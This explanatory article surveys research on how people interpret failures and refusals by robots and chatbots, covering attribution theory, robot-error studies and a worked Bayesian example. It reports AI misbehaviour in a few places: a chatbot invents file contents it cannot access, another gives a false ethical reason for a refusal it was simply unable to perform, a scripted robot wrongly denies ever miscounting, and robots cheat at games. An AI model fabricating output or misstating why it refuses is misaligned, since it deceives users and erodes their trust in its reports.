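# How people interpret failures and refusals by robots and AI assistants

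## What a failure or refusal leaves unexplained

Robots, voice assistants and chatbots regularly fail to do what people ask. When a robot drops a cup, a smart speaker plays the wrong song or a chatbot declines to answer, the person has to guess why. Psychologists call this guess an attribution, meaning a judgment about what caused a behaviour. Someone who concludes that an assistant lacks a skill will probably take the task elsewhere, while someone who thinks it could have helped may rephrase the request, argue or complain. Research on the attributions people make about machines grew out of social psychology and the study of human-robot interaction, and it now extends to large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

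A plain case is an assistant whose whole reply to a request reads "I can't help with that." Such a reply is a refusal, the term for any response that declines a request, whatever the reason. People search for causes mainly after outcomes that are unwelcome and unexpected, as the psychologist Bernard Weiner (2018) observes in a review of his field: drivers ask why the car failed to start and seldom why it started. A refusal usually fits on both counts. But the user has only five words to go on, and at least five different causes could lie behind them:

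- Inability: the system lacks the strength, skill, access or knowledge that the task needs. An assistant with no connection to the user's calendar cannot move a meeting. Where the missing thing is knowledge or certainty, researchers speak of abstention.
- Unwillingness: the system could do the task, but its goals or values lead it not to. In a language model these are leanings that training has left in it, and the word carries no claim that the model feels reluctance.
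- Prohibition: the system could do the task, but a rule from its developer, or from the operator who runs a product on top of it, forbids it. A bank's chatbot with orders to discuss only banking will decline to write a poem.
- Misunderstanding: the system took the request for a different one, and declined that.
- An outside obstacle: a server went down, say, or a separate program stepped in. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 language models, a safety filter blocked the request in about 2% of cases, and what came back was an error message.

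The filter is a borderline case because it is an obstacle outside the model but enforces somebody's rule. Outsiders probably overlook misunderstanding more easily than any other cause. *Beyond the Single Turn*, a 2026 study of people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, reports that many users thought the system had misread a harmless intent as a risky one. One user had mentioned that a single drink now made them tired, though a couple of drinks once had not. These users may have been wrong about the cause, since a system that read the remark correctly and then applied a strict rule about alcohol would have given them the same experience.

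### Why the behaviour alone cannot decide

The five causes differ in what would have changed the outcome. The assistant would have moved the meeting if it had had access to the calendar. The bank's chatbot would have written the poem if the rule hadn't existed. Clearer wording would have prevented the misunderstanding. But the user sees only one outcome under one set of conditions, and any of the five causes could have produced it. The English word "can't" adds to the ambiguity because it can mean either inability or lack of permission. A shop clerk who says "I can't give you a refund" may mean that the till is broken or that store policy forbids it, or may just want to end the conversation.

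A refusal can also have more than one cause. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals by language models into sixteen categories under the two headings of its title. The "cannot" categories include missing skills, missing information, requests that make no sense, and requests for a kind of output the model can't produce, such as a picture from a text-only model. The "should not" categories include a developer's instructions, the law and other people's privacy. The categories overlap because one request can run into several limits. If a user asks a text-only model for an obscene picture, both a content policy and a technical limit stand in the way, and removing one would leave the other in place.

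The line between unwillingness and prohibition is even less clear. Li and colleagues separate refusals that appeal to a company's policy from refusals that condemn the requested act, but they concede that the two overlap because people's ethical values shape the policies. A model trained to follow a developer's rule can be described as both unwilling and forbidden to break it. The distinction is still useful to users because it helps them judge whom to complain to and whether the same model would behave differently in another company's product.

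### A worked example

A user can still reason about which cause is likelier. Bayes' rule gives the method: the probability of a cause after some piece of evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the chance of seeing that evidence if the cause were the true one. In symbols,

P(cause | reply) = P(reply | cause) × P(cause) / P(reply),

where P(reply) is the sum of the products P(reply | cause) × P(cause) over all the causes. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity they leave out misunderstanding and outside obstacles.

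| Cause | Probability beforehand | Chance of "I can't help with that" | Probability after the refusal | Chance of an answer once the user rephrases | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 53% | 0.05 | 14% |
| Unwillingness | 0.3 | 0.5 | 26% | 0.3 | 42% |
| Prohibition | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21% | 0.4 | 44% |

For the first step, the products are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.12. They add up to 0.57, and dividing each by that sum gives 53%, 26% and 21%. The user began at 50%, 30% and 20% and has learned almost nothing, because the sentence is about equally likely whatever the cause. Then the user rewords the request and gets an answer. A system that lacked the ability would rarely manage that, so its row gets a chance of only 0.05. Multiplying again gives 0.015, 0.045 and 0.048, which add up to 0.108, and the probability of inability falls to 14%. The answer does little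 to distinguish unwillingness from prohibition, though, since rephrasing gets past a leaning about as often as it gets past a rule.

This result depends much on two assumptions. The first is that misunderstanding is not a possible cause. Had it been included, it would have received a good share of the probability after the answer, because rephrasing a request is well suited to clearing up a misunderstanding. The second is the figure of 0.05, which assumes that a system without the ability will seldom produce an answer, though language models sometimes do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines logs of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no tools in that set-up. In one log, a user asked the chatbot to show the contents of a file. It first replied, correctly, that it had no access to any such file, but after repeated requests it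 invented the contents. If systems without the ability produced an answer 30% of the time, the final probabilities in the example would be 49% for inability, 25% for unwillingness and 26% for prohibition, roughly where the user started. So an answer on the second try is good evidence of ability only if the user can check it.

### Blame, sympathy and two kinds of trust

People care about the cause of a failure for moral as well as practical reasons, and the standard account of why is Weiner's. His theory grew from research on success and failure at school and in similar settings. *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) tabulates studies in which people mostly explain results by ability and effort. Both causes lie within the person, but they differ in controllability, which is whether the person could have changed the cause at will. A student who fails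 after skipping the reading to go to parties could have studied, whereas one who worked hard but lacks the aptitude could not have passed by choosing to. Blame presupposes that the person could have done otherwise, so observers who attribute a failure to lack of effort tend to feel anger and to blame the student, and may refuse to help. When they attribute the same failure to lack of ability, they tend to feel sympathy and to help.

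The evidence for this is strong where people judge people. Weiner (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarised an early experiment he ran with Andy Kukla, in which observers punished failure most when the person had high ability but made little effort. Reisenzein (2014), reviewing the theory from outside Weiner's group, judged that probably no other theory tracing emotions to beliefs has been tested so extensively. Van der Woerdt and Haselager, in *When robots appear to have a mind*, tested whether the pattern carries over to machines, using videos of failing robots.

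Refusals by AI systems do not fit the example of the two students neatly. Weiner allows that a cause outside the agent may still be under somebody else's control, as when a student has an unfair teacher. Prohibition is similar, because the assistant could not have changed the rule but the company that wrote it could have. On Weiner's account, a user who recognises a prohibition should therefore direct any anger at the company. Users may also direct anger over an inability at the developer, if they think it could have built in the missing skill and did not bother. Unwillingness is the only cause on the list that invites blame of the system itself.

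Stability, another property in Weiner's scheme, affects whether to try again. In his example, someone turns down a date because they have married or because they have the flu, and asking again next week makes sense only if the reason was the flu. A server outage is also temporary, but the lack of a skill will probably last at least until the next version of the product comes out.

The inferred cause also affects trust, both in the agent's competence (its ability to do the job) and in its integrity (its honesty and adherence to acceptable principles). Inability lowers trust in the agent's competence at that task but need not affect trust in its integrity. Unwillingness leaves trust in its competence intact, and the effect on trust in its integrity depends on whether the user accepts the principle behind the refusal. In either case, a false reason damages trust in the agent's integrity once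 the user discovers it. Saying "I can't" when the truth is "I won't" also makes a system seem somewhat less competent, even if the user never discovers the truth.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals increase trust in a system's other answers, since a system that declines when unsure ought to be more reliable when it does answer. The 599 participants each rated 18 replies, and some of them saw occasional or frequent refusals that read, in full, "I'm unable to answer that question." These participants did not rate the remaining answers as any more accurate than others rated the answers of a system that never refused. The ratings measured perceived accuracy, so they don't show whether anyone thought the refusing system more honest.

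### What each kind of system lets people observe

People interpreting a robot's failure rely mostly on its visible movement. If a robot arm closes its gripper on a cup and stops, the cup may be too heavy, a motor may have failed, or the arm may be waiting for an instruction. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, point out that a plain failure often reveals neither what the robot was about to do nor what prevented it, and that robots sometimes fail before they have moved at all. When a robot never moves, many explanations would fit. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robots decline instructions they ought to decline, lists some of them. The robot might have been told to fetch the warm cup when its camera cannot register temperature, asked for someone's favourite snack without being told which one that is, or asked to put a chair inside a mug.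 The benchmark's model replies name the obstacle in each case, which an observer could not learn by watching the robot. Even clear movement leaves room for disagreement. Van der Woerdt and Haselager staged their robots' failures to suggest one cause or the other, but they acknowledge that observers may always differ over the reasons for a robot's behaviour.

A voice assistant turns speech into text, matches the text to a command and carries the command out, but the user hears only the result. Some wrong answers show which step failed. A user who asks for the weather in Austin and hears the forecast for Boston knows that the assistant misheard the city. A user who hears "Sorry, I can't help with that" can't tell whether the assistant misheard the request or heard it correctly but lacked the function. Repeating the request more slowly, which is the obvious thing to try, tests only the first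 possibility.

Chatbots differ from both because people judge them by their text, which can include a reason. Li and colleagues explain that a claim of inability puts responsibility on the speaker, an appeal to rules puts it on an outside authority, and a moral objection puts it on the person who asked. In their data, 23% of refusals included no reason and only 1% claimed inability. These figures come from harmful requests, where inability is seldom the issue, and would surely be different for everyday ones.

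The reason a system gives for a refusal is also generated by that system, and it can be wrong. In the logs studied in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, one chatbot refused to collect data from a website, saying that this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. The model had no internet access, so it could not have read the site anyway. Anyone who believed the reply would have thought the chatbot was unwilling rather than unable. The chatbots in those logs are several generations old, and many current ones can browse the web, but users still cannot tell from the text of a refusal whether the stated reason is the real one. When a conversation stops after a refusal, a researcher reading the log also cannot tell whether the user believed the reason, found the answer somewhere else or gave up.

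## Whether people take a robot's failure for inability or unwillingness

In experiments so far, people shown a failing robot notice when the failure looks deliberate and judge the robot a little more harshly for it, but they seldom react as strongly as they would to a person.

### A toy dropped and a toy thrown away

Van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people from a university population online videos in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, failed at seven tasks. For 31 participants, the failures were made to look like a lack of ability, and for the other 32, like a lack of effort. In one task, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. In the ability version, the giraffe fell from its hands on the way. In the effort version, the robot gripped the giraffe properly and then threw it away.

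After each video, participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Five questions covered the robot's control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions. The researchers averaged the answers to these five into a score for agency, the capacity to act on goals independently. Ten more covered blame, feelings towards the robot and what the participant would do with it.

| Rating (1 to 5) | Robot seemed unable | Robot seemed not to try | Significant difference |
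|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 | yes |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 | yes |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 | yes |
| Anger | 2.30 | 2.48 | no |
| Pity | 1.74 | 1.77 | no |
| Willingness to help | 3.12 | 3.03 | no |

The gap in agency is close to one standard deviation, so people clearly told the two kinds of failure apart. The gaps in blame and disappointment are smaller, and were the only significant ones among the ten questions on responsibility. Running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. Under the simplest correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten, the gap in disappointment (p = 0.003) would still be significant, but the gap in blame (p = 0.019) would not.

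All the blame scores are also low. On most of the scales a 1 meant "not at all", so an average of 2.04 is about one step above no blame. When asked about the robot's agency and inner experience, participants denied them outright 44% of the time when the robot seemed unable and 26% of the time when it seemed not to try. Participants did not show the extra anger or reluctance to help that Weiner's theory predicts. They were about as willing to help the robot that threw the toy as the one that dropped it.

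"Lack of effort" only loosely describes the robot throwing the giraffe. Weiner's lazy student skips the reading, but this robot did the hard part of the task and then undid it, which looks more like refusing than slacking. The videos therefore contrast inability with unwillingness more than ability with effort. That makes them more useful for understanding refusals, but it weakens the comparison with Weiner's students.

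The researchers suggest that the results could also be explained by surprise. The robot that threw things surprised people more than the robot that dropped them, and people more readily see a mind behind behaviour they can't predict. When the researchers controlled for ratings of predictability, the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared, and the difference in agency shrank until it was barely significant (p = 0.038). Participants may have blamed the robot just for behaving oddly. But they rated everything at the same point, so the throw could instead have surprised them because it looked deliberate. Settling this would require a video of an accident as startling as a throw, such as a motor fault that flings the giraffe across the room.

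### Accidents that people call deliberate

Each of those videos contained a clue to the cause, but many real failures don't. Without a clue, people tend to assume that another person acted on purpose, which psychologists call the intentionality bias. The standard method for studying it comes from Rosset, who in 2008 gave people one-sentence descriptions of acts such as breaking a vase and asked whether the person had meant to do it. Those who had only 2.4 seconds to answer said more often that the act was intentional. Rosset concluded that people assume intention by default and need extra mental effort to see an act as accidental.

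Zerka (2023), in *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, adapted the method for robots with an online panel in Poland. Each of the 206 participants in the main analysis saw a picture of a human, a humanlike robot or a mechanical-looking robot, then judged a list of acts. The list included nine acts that people usually call accidents, such as burning a meal or stepping in a puddle. Participants called these acts deliberate more often when the picture showed a robot, whether or not the participants had to hurry. Zerka suggests that people think robots don't make mistakes, so when one burns a meal, they suppose it was programmed to.

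That explanation fits the accidents but not the rest of Zerka's data. In a pilot survey, 57% of people said that a human who ignored a question had done so on purpose, but only 26% said this of a robot. For kicking a dog, the figures were 55% and 19%. If people thought robots never erred, they should have called these acts deliberate too. It seems more likely that they thought the robot had made a mistake, such as not hearing the question or not seeing the dog. In the main experiment, people's judgments of the robot and the human did not differ reliably for such acts, so the pilot result needs confirming. It is still relevant to assistants, because ignoring a question is much closer to what they do than stepping in a puddle.

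The effect of time pressure is also less clear than Rosset's theory implies. It raised the share of "on purpose" answers from 25% to 36% for accidents, but lowered it from 69% to 52% for acts that people usually call deliberate. More guessing by rushed participants would produce the same pattern.

People who watch a robot fail, rather than read about one failing, often think it had physical difficulty. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants bet on how a robot would perform in a video and then described what had happened. The researchers staged several kinds of error, and only one was meant to show the robot struggling to move an object, but many participants reported such a struggle in videos of the other kinds. Most of the disagreement over what counted as a success concerned a robot that put a reusable thermos in the trash, which is a failure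 only to someone who knows that the owner wanted to keep it.

### A robot that someone told what to say

A related tendency is the correspondence bias, in which people take what someone says or does as a sign of that person's own attitude, even when they know the situation required it. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), in *Exploring the Influence of Human-Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, cite an experiment with SoftBank's humanoid robot Pepper as evidence that people show this bias toward machines too.

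In that experiment, 231 American adults, all of whom favoured legal medical marijuana, watched a one-minute video in which either Pepper or a human argued for or against legalisation. The experimenters told some viewers that the speaker had chosen the position and others that the speaker had been assigned it. Viewers then rated the speaker's true belief on a 7-point scale, where low scores meant opposition to legalisation.

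Viewers tended to think that both the human and the robot believed what they said, even when the speech was assigned. This bias was stronger for the robot, and the difference came from the unpopular speech, which argued against legalisation. After hearing it, viewers rated the human's true attitude at 3.89, near the middle of the scale, and the robot's at 2.56. They were also more confident about the robot's beliefs than about the human's, and knowing that the speaker had no choice did not make them less sure.

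An assistant following its developer's rule is in much the same position as a robot giving an assigned speech. If people treat the rule as the assistant's own attitude, they will tend to think it is unwilling to do something it is not allowed to do. The experiment tested how people interpret an opinion, though, and they may interpret a refusal differently. Viewers also took some account of the assignment. They formed a better impression of Pepper when someone had assigned it the unpopular speech than when it had supposedly chosen it (4.71 against 3.90), but they made no such allowance for the human.

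The researchers doubt that "error" is the right word for what viewers did when they equated Pepper's attitude with its script. A person who reads out an assigned speech may privately disagree with it, but a programmed machine presumably has no private opinion, so the viewers may have been reasoning sensibly.

### Robots that cheat or deny a prize

Participants in the studies so far were spectators, but Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, studied people whom a robot had wronged. Forty undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that showed them a bonsai tree, made small talk and praised their shoes. Each participant then did a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for finding at least seven items in two minutes, while Robovie kept count. Robovie wrongly announced that the participant had found only five.

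*Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) contains the robot's script for the dispute that followed. When a participant objected, Robovie replied, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." It then said that the participant must be mistaken and had seemed nervous, and that the judgment was Robovie's responsibility.

In interviews afterwards, 65% of participants held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average they held it less accountable than they would a human but more than they would a vending machine. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), a news article on the research.

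Participants who accused Robovie of lying had dismissed the simpler explanation that it could not count well, since a lie requires the speaker to know the right number. The script gave them reason to, because the robot denied that it could make such a mistake and claimed authority over the result. A robot that admitted it might have miscounted might have drawn less blame, but no participant met one. The participants had also just lost money. People who play games with computers tend to blame the computer when they lose and credit themselves when they win, as van der Woerdt and Haselager note, and that habit does not require any belief about the machine's motives. Kahn's participants, however, had a real grievance because Robovie had miscounted.

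Cheating gives people a stronger reason to infer a motive than most failures do, because the robot gains by it. In a 2010 experiment, Short and colleagues had a humanoid robot play rock-paper-scissors against people, cheating in two groups and playing fairly in a third. People who played a cheating robot rated the game as less fair and honest, and Esposito and colleagues report that the cheating led people to attribute intent to the robot much more strongly. A random fault would make the human win about as often as the robot, so errors that always favour the robot are hard to explain as faults. Dropping a cup or mishearing a request doesn't benefit the robot, so results on cheating probably overstate how often people would see intent in such failures.

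The kind of error a robot makes also affects how people explain it. Esposito and colleagues describe an experiment by Ciardo and colleagues in which people played music with iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. People treated a plainly mechanical error as a glitch in the design, but when the error was more humanlike, they were inclined to explain the robot's behaviour by mental states.

### Whether a humanlike body makes errors look deliberate

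NAO, Pepper, Robovie and iCub all have humanlike bodies, so the results might not hold for a robot arm or a vacuum cleaner. Esposito and colleagues predict that observers will tend to see purpose in a humanoid robot's error, but an accident or a design fault in a mechanical robot's. They propose this as a question for study and report no data. They also state that nobody had yet compared a humanlike and a mechanical robot making the same error.

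Zerka's experiment came close to that comparison, and participants called accidents deliberate at about the same rate whether they saw a humanlike or a mechanical robot. Zerka acknowledges that the test may have been too weak, since participants saw only a still picture and then read sentences. In a follow-up experiment, some participants first watched a 23-second video of a robot of the opposite type. The type of robot again made no significant difference, but the video lowered the rate of "on purpose" answers for accidents from 33% to 26%. One explanation Zerka offers for the drop is that a robot in motion looks less like a machine that never errs.

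A robot's appearance can change how much people blame it for a decision. Van der Woerdt and Haselager summarise two studies in which Malle and colleagues showed people drawings of a human, a humanoid robot and a mechanical robot, each responding to a moral dilemma. People blamed the humanoid robot about as much as the human for a decision that violated a social norm, and they blamed the mechanical robot much less. But a moral dilemma presents the act as a decision from the start, so these studies don't show whether appearance can make an apparent accident look like a decision. Zerka's results offer little support for the idea that it can.

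### When people can see an outside cause

A visible outside cause has a clearer effect than the robot's appearance. In *The robot saw it coming*, Merdin-Uygur and Ozturkcan (2024) asked 208 adults to imagine a robot waiter that falls over and breaks the dishes. Half read that a person had hit the robot's leg, and the other half read only that the robot fell. On a 7-point scale, attitudes towards the robot averaged 4.28 when a person had caused the fall and 3.39 when no cause was given. Willingness to engage with the robot averaged 4.79 and 3.99 respectively. In a second experiment, 202 adults watched a short animation of a robot failing to lift a box, and the gap in attitudes was wider, at 4.92 against 2.80.

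These figures fit the idea that people excuse a failure when they can see that something else caused it. They don't show what people inferred when no cause was visible, because the questions measured liking. A robot that falls over for no apparent reason probably strikes most people as badly made, which is a judgment of inability. Sympathy could also explain part of the gap, since one group had just read about somebody hitting a robot. Merdin-Uygur and Ozturkcan also suggest that observers think a robot deserves its failure less when a person interfered. But the average deservingness score they report is higher with interference (2.33) than without (2.21), so this explanation is doubtful, even though the effect on attitudes appeared in both experiments.

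### Choosing without a mind

Someone who says that the robot chose to throw the toy giraffe away need not believe that it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as if it had beliefs and goals, while someone taking the design stance asks what its makers built it to do. "It threw the toy on purpose" fits either stance, since it can mean that the robot wanted the toy gone or that throwing was part of its program and no motor slipped. Both meanings rule out inability, but only the first seems to attribute a mind to the robot.

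The ratings that van der Woerdt and Haselager collected do not separate the two meanings well. Besides agency, they asked participants about the robot's experience, meaning whether it had beliefs, desires and emotions. The two scores were strongly correlated (0.85). Participants may have believed that a robot that makes decisions also has feelings, or they may have taken all the questions to be about how lifelike the robot looked. The researchers add that asking whether a robot has "a mind of its own" can suggest that it might, which would inflate the scores.

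In interviews, which leave people more room to explain themselves, many of Kahn and colleagues' participants described Robovie as having mental, emotional and social qualities. But people who treated the robot sociably did not always hold it responsible. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, 92% had talked with Robovie before the game in ways that went beyond what politeness requires, while only 65% later held it accountable to any degree. Kahn's team proposed that people place social robots in a new category between machines and humans. If so, a yes-or-no question about whether people believe the robot has a mind may not capture their view.

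Participants in Zerka's survey could answer only "on purpose" or "by accident". A participant who ticked "on purpose" for the burnt meal might have been blaming the robot or the people who programmed it, and the data would not show which.

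## Technical faults, social norm violations and other kinds of robot failure

How people explain a robot's failure depends partly on the kind of failure. People explain a robot freezing with its arm in the air differently from a robot talking over its user, even if a programming fault caused both. Researchers sort robot failures in two main ways. One separates technical faults, such as freezing or dropping things, from breaches of social norms, such as interrupting. The other uses the categories of slip, lapse and mistake from the study of human error.

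*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, defines failure broadly as any departure from ideal, normal or correct functioning, including behaviour that the makers intended but that strikes people as wrong. The review also distinguishes failures from their causes. For example, poor lighting (a fault) can make face-recognition software misidentify someone (an error), and the robot might then greet that person by the wrong name (a failure). The person hears only the wrong name, and even trained roboticists often cannot trace such a symptom to its cause, according to research that the review cites.

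### Technical failures and social norm violations

The distinction between technical and social failures comes from Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*. They reviewed 201 videos from five earlier experiments, in which robots served drinks, helped people assemble toys, asked pedestrians for directions or learned a task from a person who guided their arms. They found 578 error situations and classed 427 as social norm violations, in which the robot departs from the usual script of an encounter or gives the wrong social signals. Examples are asking again for directions that it has already acknowledged, or looking away from the person it is talking to. They classed the other 151 as technical failures, such as losing hold of an object.

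During technical failures, people laughed about three times as often as during social norm violations (0.33 against 0.10 times per situation), smiled more and looked at the experimenter twice as often. During norm violations, they kept talking to the robot, saying and repeating task-related sentences. Giuliani and colleagues infer that people can tell when a problem is purely technical and then stop addressing the robot.

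Part of this has simpler explanations. In many of the norm violations, the robot didn't understand what someone had said, and people would naturally repeat themselves whatever they thought the cause was. The statistics also treat the 578 situations as separate observations, although only 137 people took part, so someone who laughed a lot could be counted many times.

One episode shows an onlooker's explanation for a robot's behaviour changing while the behaviour stayed the same. A robot bartender could not understand a customer and kept asking for his order. Another member of the group smiled, sometimes laughed, and looked back and forth between the robot and the customer. When the experimenter announced a system error, the onlooker stopped smiling and kept looking at the experimenter, although the robot was still asking for the order.

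The two people who coded the videos also disagreed at times. When a robot said it had not understood, a coder with a technical outlook would tend to see a speech recognition failure, while one with a social outlook might see nothing wrong, since people also ask each other to repeat things. The coders eventually agreed to code every situation from the participant's point of view.

Honig and Oron-Gilad later fitted the distinction into a wider scheme, which separates technical failures, caused by hardware or software problems, from interaction failures, caused by uncertainty in dealing with people, other machines and the surroundings. Interaction failures include the user's errors as well as the robot's norm violations. Nearly all the studies they reviewed had used technical failures, only a few had looked at norm violations, and none had focused on user errors. Voice assistants and chatbots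 don't handle objects, and many of their failures, such as ignoring a question or answering a different one, look more like the social kind that few of these studies examined.

### A faulty robot that people liked more

*To Err is Robot*, by Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, reports an experiment in which some participants met both kinds of error in one session. Forty-five people answered questions from a NAO robot and then followed its instructions to build things out of LEGO, while a hidden researcher controlled it. For 21 of them, the robot made eight errors. Four violated social norms: the robot cut off an answer after 2.5 seconds, twice fell silent for 15 seconds, and told the participant to throw three blocks on the floor. The other four were technical: it stopped in the middle of a word, twice got stuck repeating itself, and failed to grasp a board that the participant held out.

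Participants liked the faulty robot better, rating its likability 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for the flawless one. They did not rate it as significantly less intelligent or more humanlike. Mirnig and colleagues attribute the result to the pratfall effect, a finding from the 1960s that people can find someone more attractive after a blunder.

The evidence for this is weak. The likability result (p = 0.044) would not be statistically significant after correcting for the three ratings tested. Most participants had never dealt with a robot, and none of the errors had consequences for them. Everyone in the faulty group encountered both kinds of error, so we can't tell from the ratings which kind made the robot likeable. Liking a robot is also different from thinking it competent. Mirnig and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Ragni and colleagues in which people enjoyed playing against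 a robot more when it made errors, but judged it less competent and less reliable.

The experiment did not reproduce the earlier pattern of reactions either. Participants smiled, laughed and spoke about equally often during both kinds of error. They shifted their gaze more during technical failures, whereas people in the earlier videos did so more during norm violations. So an observer, or a robot with a camera, could not yet use laughter or gaze shifts to tell which kind of failure people think they have seen.

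In interviews afterwards, one participant said the errors were just what one would expect from technology. Another had suspected that the mistake was their own, a possibility that studies of spectators can't detect. When the robot failed to close its hand on the board, participants repeated the command "grasp!" about four times on average, and one did so seven times. Repeating the command would make sense if they thought the robot had not heard them, but much less sense if they thought its hand was broken.

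### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason sorted human errors in 1990 by the stage at which an action goes wrong. Researchers have since applied three of his categories to robots:

- A slip is a sound plan that the agent carries out badly. A robot arm reaches for a bottle, but its gripper doesn't open and it pushes the bottle along the table.
- A lapse is a sound plan that the agent loses along the way. In people this is a failure of memory or attention, such as forgetting to switch something off. The nearest equivalent in a robot is an arm that moves to the bottle, freezes and eventually goes back to its resting position.
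- A mistake is a wrong plan that the agent carries out well. The arm picks up a stapler without difficulty and puts it in the trash instead of the bottle.

This scheme partly matches the division into technical and social failures. Giuliani and colleagues observe that technical failures are usually slips or lapses, while norm violations often come from faulty planning. For example, a robot that asks for the same directions twice may speak clearly but has chosen the wrong thing to say.

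Reason's scheme also has a fourth category, the deliberate violation. Honig and Oron-Gilad apply it to people, such as a user who directs a robot to run into a wall. Studies that classify a robot's own errors tend to leave this category out, presumably because robots don't set out to break rules. A social norm violation doesn't have to be intentional, so it is not a violation in Reason's sense, but an observer who sees a robot break a social norm may well think it did so on purpose.

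### Betting on a robot that has just failed

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* compared slips, lapses and mistakes by having people stake money. A robot arm had to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. Each of the 326 participants first saw one of 11 videos. Five showed a failure: a slip, a lapse or one of three mistakes, in which the arm put a reusable thermos or a stapler in the trash, or a marker in a mug. Another five showed the same failures, each followed immediately by a success, and the last showed only a success. Everyone then watched two more videos in which the robot succeeded.

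Participants started with $10. Before each video they bet $2 on either the robot or a fair coin toss, and they lost the $2 if their choice failed. Anyone who bet on the robot presumably thought it had at least an even chance of succeeding. Participants also rated their confidence in each bet from 1 to 5, which the researchers counted as positive for the robot and negative for the coin. Someone who bet on the robot with a confidence of 4, saw it fail and then bet on the coin with a confidence of 2 would go from 4 to −2, a change of −6. The table gives the average change between the first bet and the second.

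| What the first video showed | Change after the failure alone | Change when a success followed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: the gripper pushes the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: the arm freezes | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: marker put in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: stapler put in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: thermos put in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | | +1.31 |

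Mistakes counted against the robot less than slips or lapses did, but the researchers call the evidence for a difference between the failures weak. After correction for the three planned tests, the p-value was 0.068, above the preregistered threshold of 0.05. Each average in the failure column also has a standard error of more than 0.8, so neighbouring rows don't differ reliably. The difference between the slip and the thermos is much clearer than the order of the rows between them.

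The researchers suggest why a mistake might do less damage, but they did not test these explanations. A robot that throws away the wrong object has at least shown that it can grasp, carry and release one. A participant who had seen the stapler video wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." The stapler and the thermos were the wrong objects but ended up in the right place, whereas the marker ended up in the wrong place too. A thermos also holds a drink, as a water bottle does. Of those who saw the thermos go into the trash, 42% counted the task as done, although the water bottle was still on the table. The researchers added the stapler and marker videos after discovering this.

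Some participants explained the marker video as disobedience, thinking the robot could have moved the bottle but did something else instead. The bets don't distinguish people who think the robot is disobedient from people who think it is clumsy, because both have reason to choose the coin. The bets measure how strongly people expect the robot to succeed, not whether they would blame it for failing.

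Confidence recovered quickly, though not quite completely. After the two successful videos, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. One who had seen the marker video wrote that the error "has been resolved", which implies a temporary cause and so, in Weiner's scheme, no reason to stop asking. But participants whose first video had ended in failure averaged 3.88 after the two successes, against 4.58 for those whose first video had included a success. The researchers found no reliable difference between a failure that the robot corrected at once and no failure at all. With about 30 people per video, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the corrected failure did score lower than the plain success. No participant saw the robot fail in more than one video, so the study doesn't show how confidence holds up when failures keep recurring.

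### What each kind of failure suggests about its cause

Slips are probably the easiest failures to attribute to inability, because people can see the robot attempt the right action and fail. A frozen arm usually suggests a malfunction too, but in some situations a pause can seem normal. In *Helping or watching it happen*, Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia (2026) studied 17 people playing Tic-Tac-Toe with balls against a humanoid robot called Epi. Epi sometimes held its hand above the board for 4 or 10 seconds before placing its ball. Stedtler and colleagues point out that such a delay can look like thinking, unless the robot drops the ball and keeps waiting. In one game, Epi failed to pick up its ball and moved its empty hand to a square. Its opponent then blocked the line that a ball there would have opened, as if Epi had placed one.

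How researchers classify a pause also depends on the setting. Mirnig and colleagues counted a 15-second silence as a social norm violation because it came in the middle of a conversation, while the betting study classified a 15-second freeze as a lapse. Participants could judge only from the setting whether the robot was being rude or had broken down, and some did not notice anything wrong. In 10 of the 38 silences in Mirnig's experiment, the participant was still busy with the LEGO or just waited.

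The apparent and actual causes of a robot's behaviour differ most when it is rude. A person who cut off an answer after 2.5 seconds would seem impatient, but the robot NAO did so because researchers had programmed it to. In a commercial robot, the cause might be software that mistakes a pause for breath for the end of a sentence. Mirnig and colleagues accept that an expert might call every robot error technical, but they sort errors by how people are likely to perceive them. Calling an error a social norm violation is therefore a prediction about how people will interpret it. Honig and Oron-Gilad mention a robot programmed to greet people with "goodbye". Visitors might feel it was sending them away, but the fault would lie with whoever wrote the greeting.

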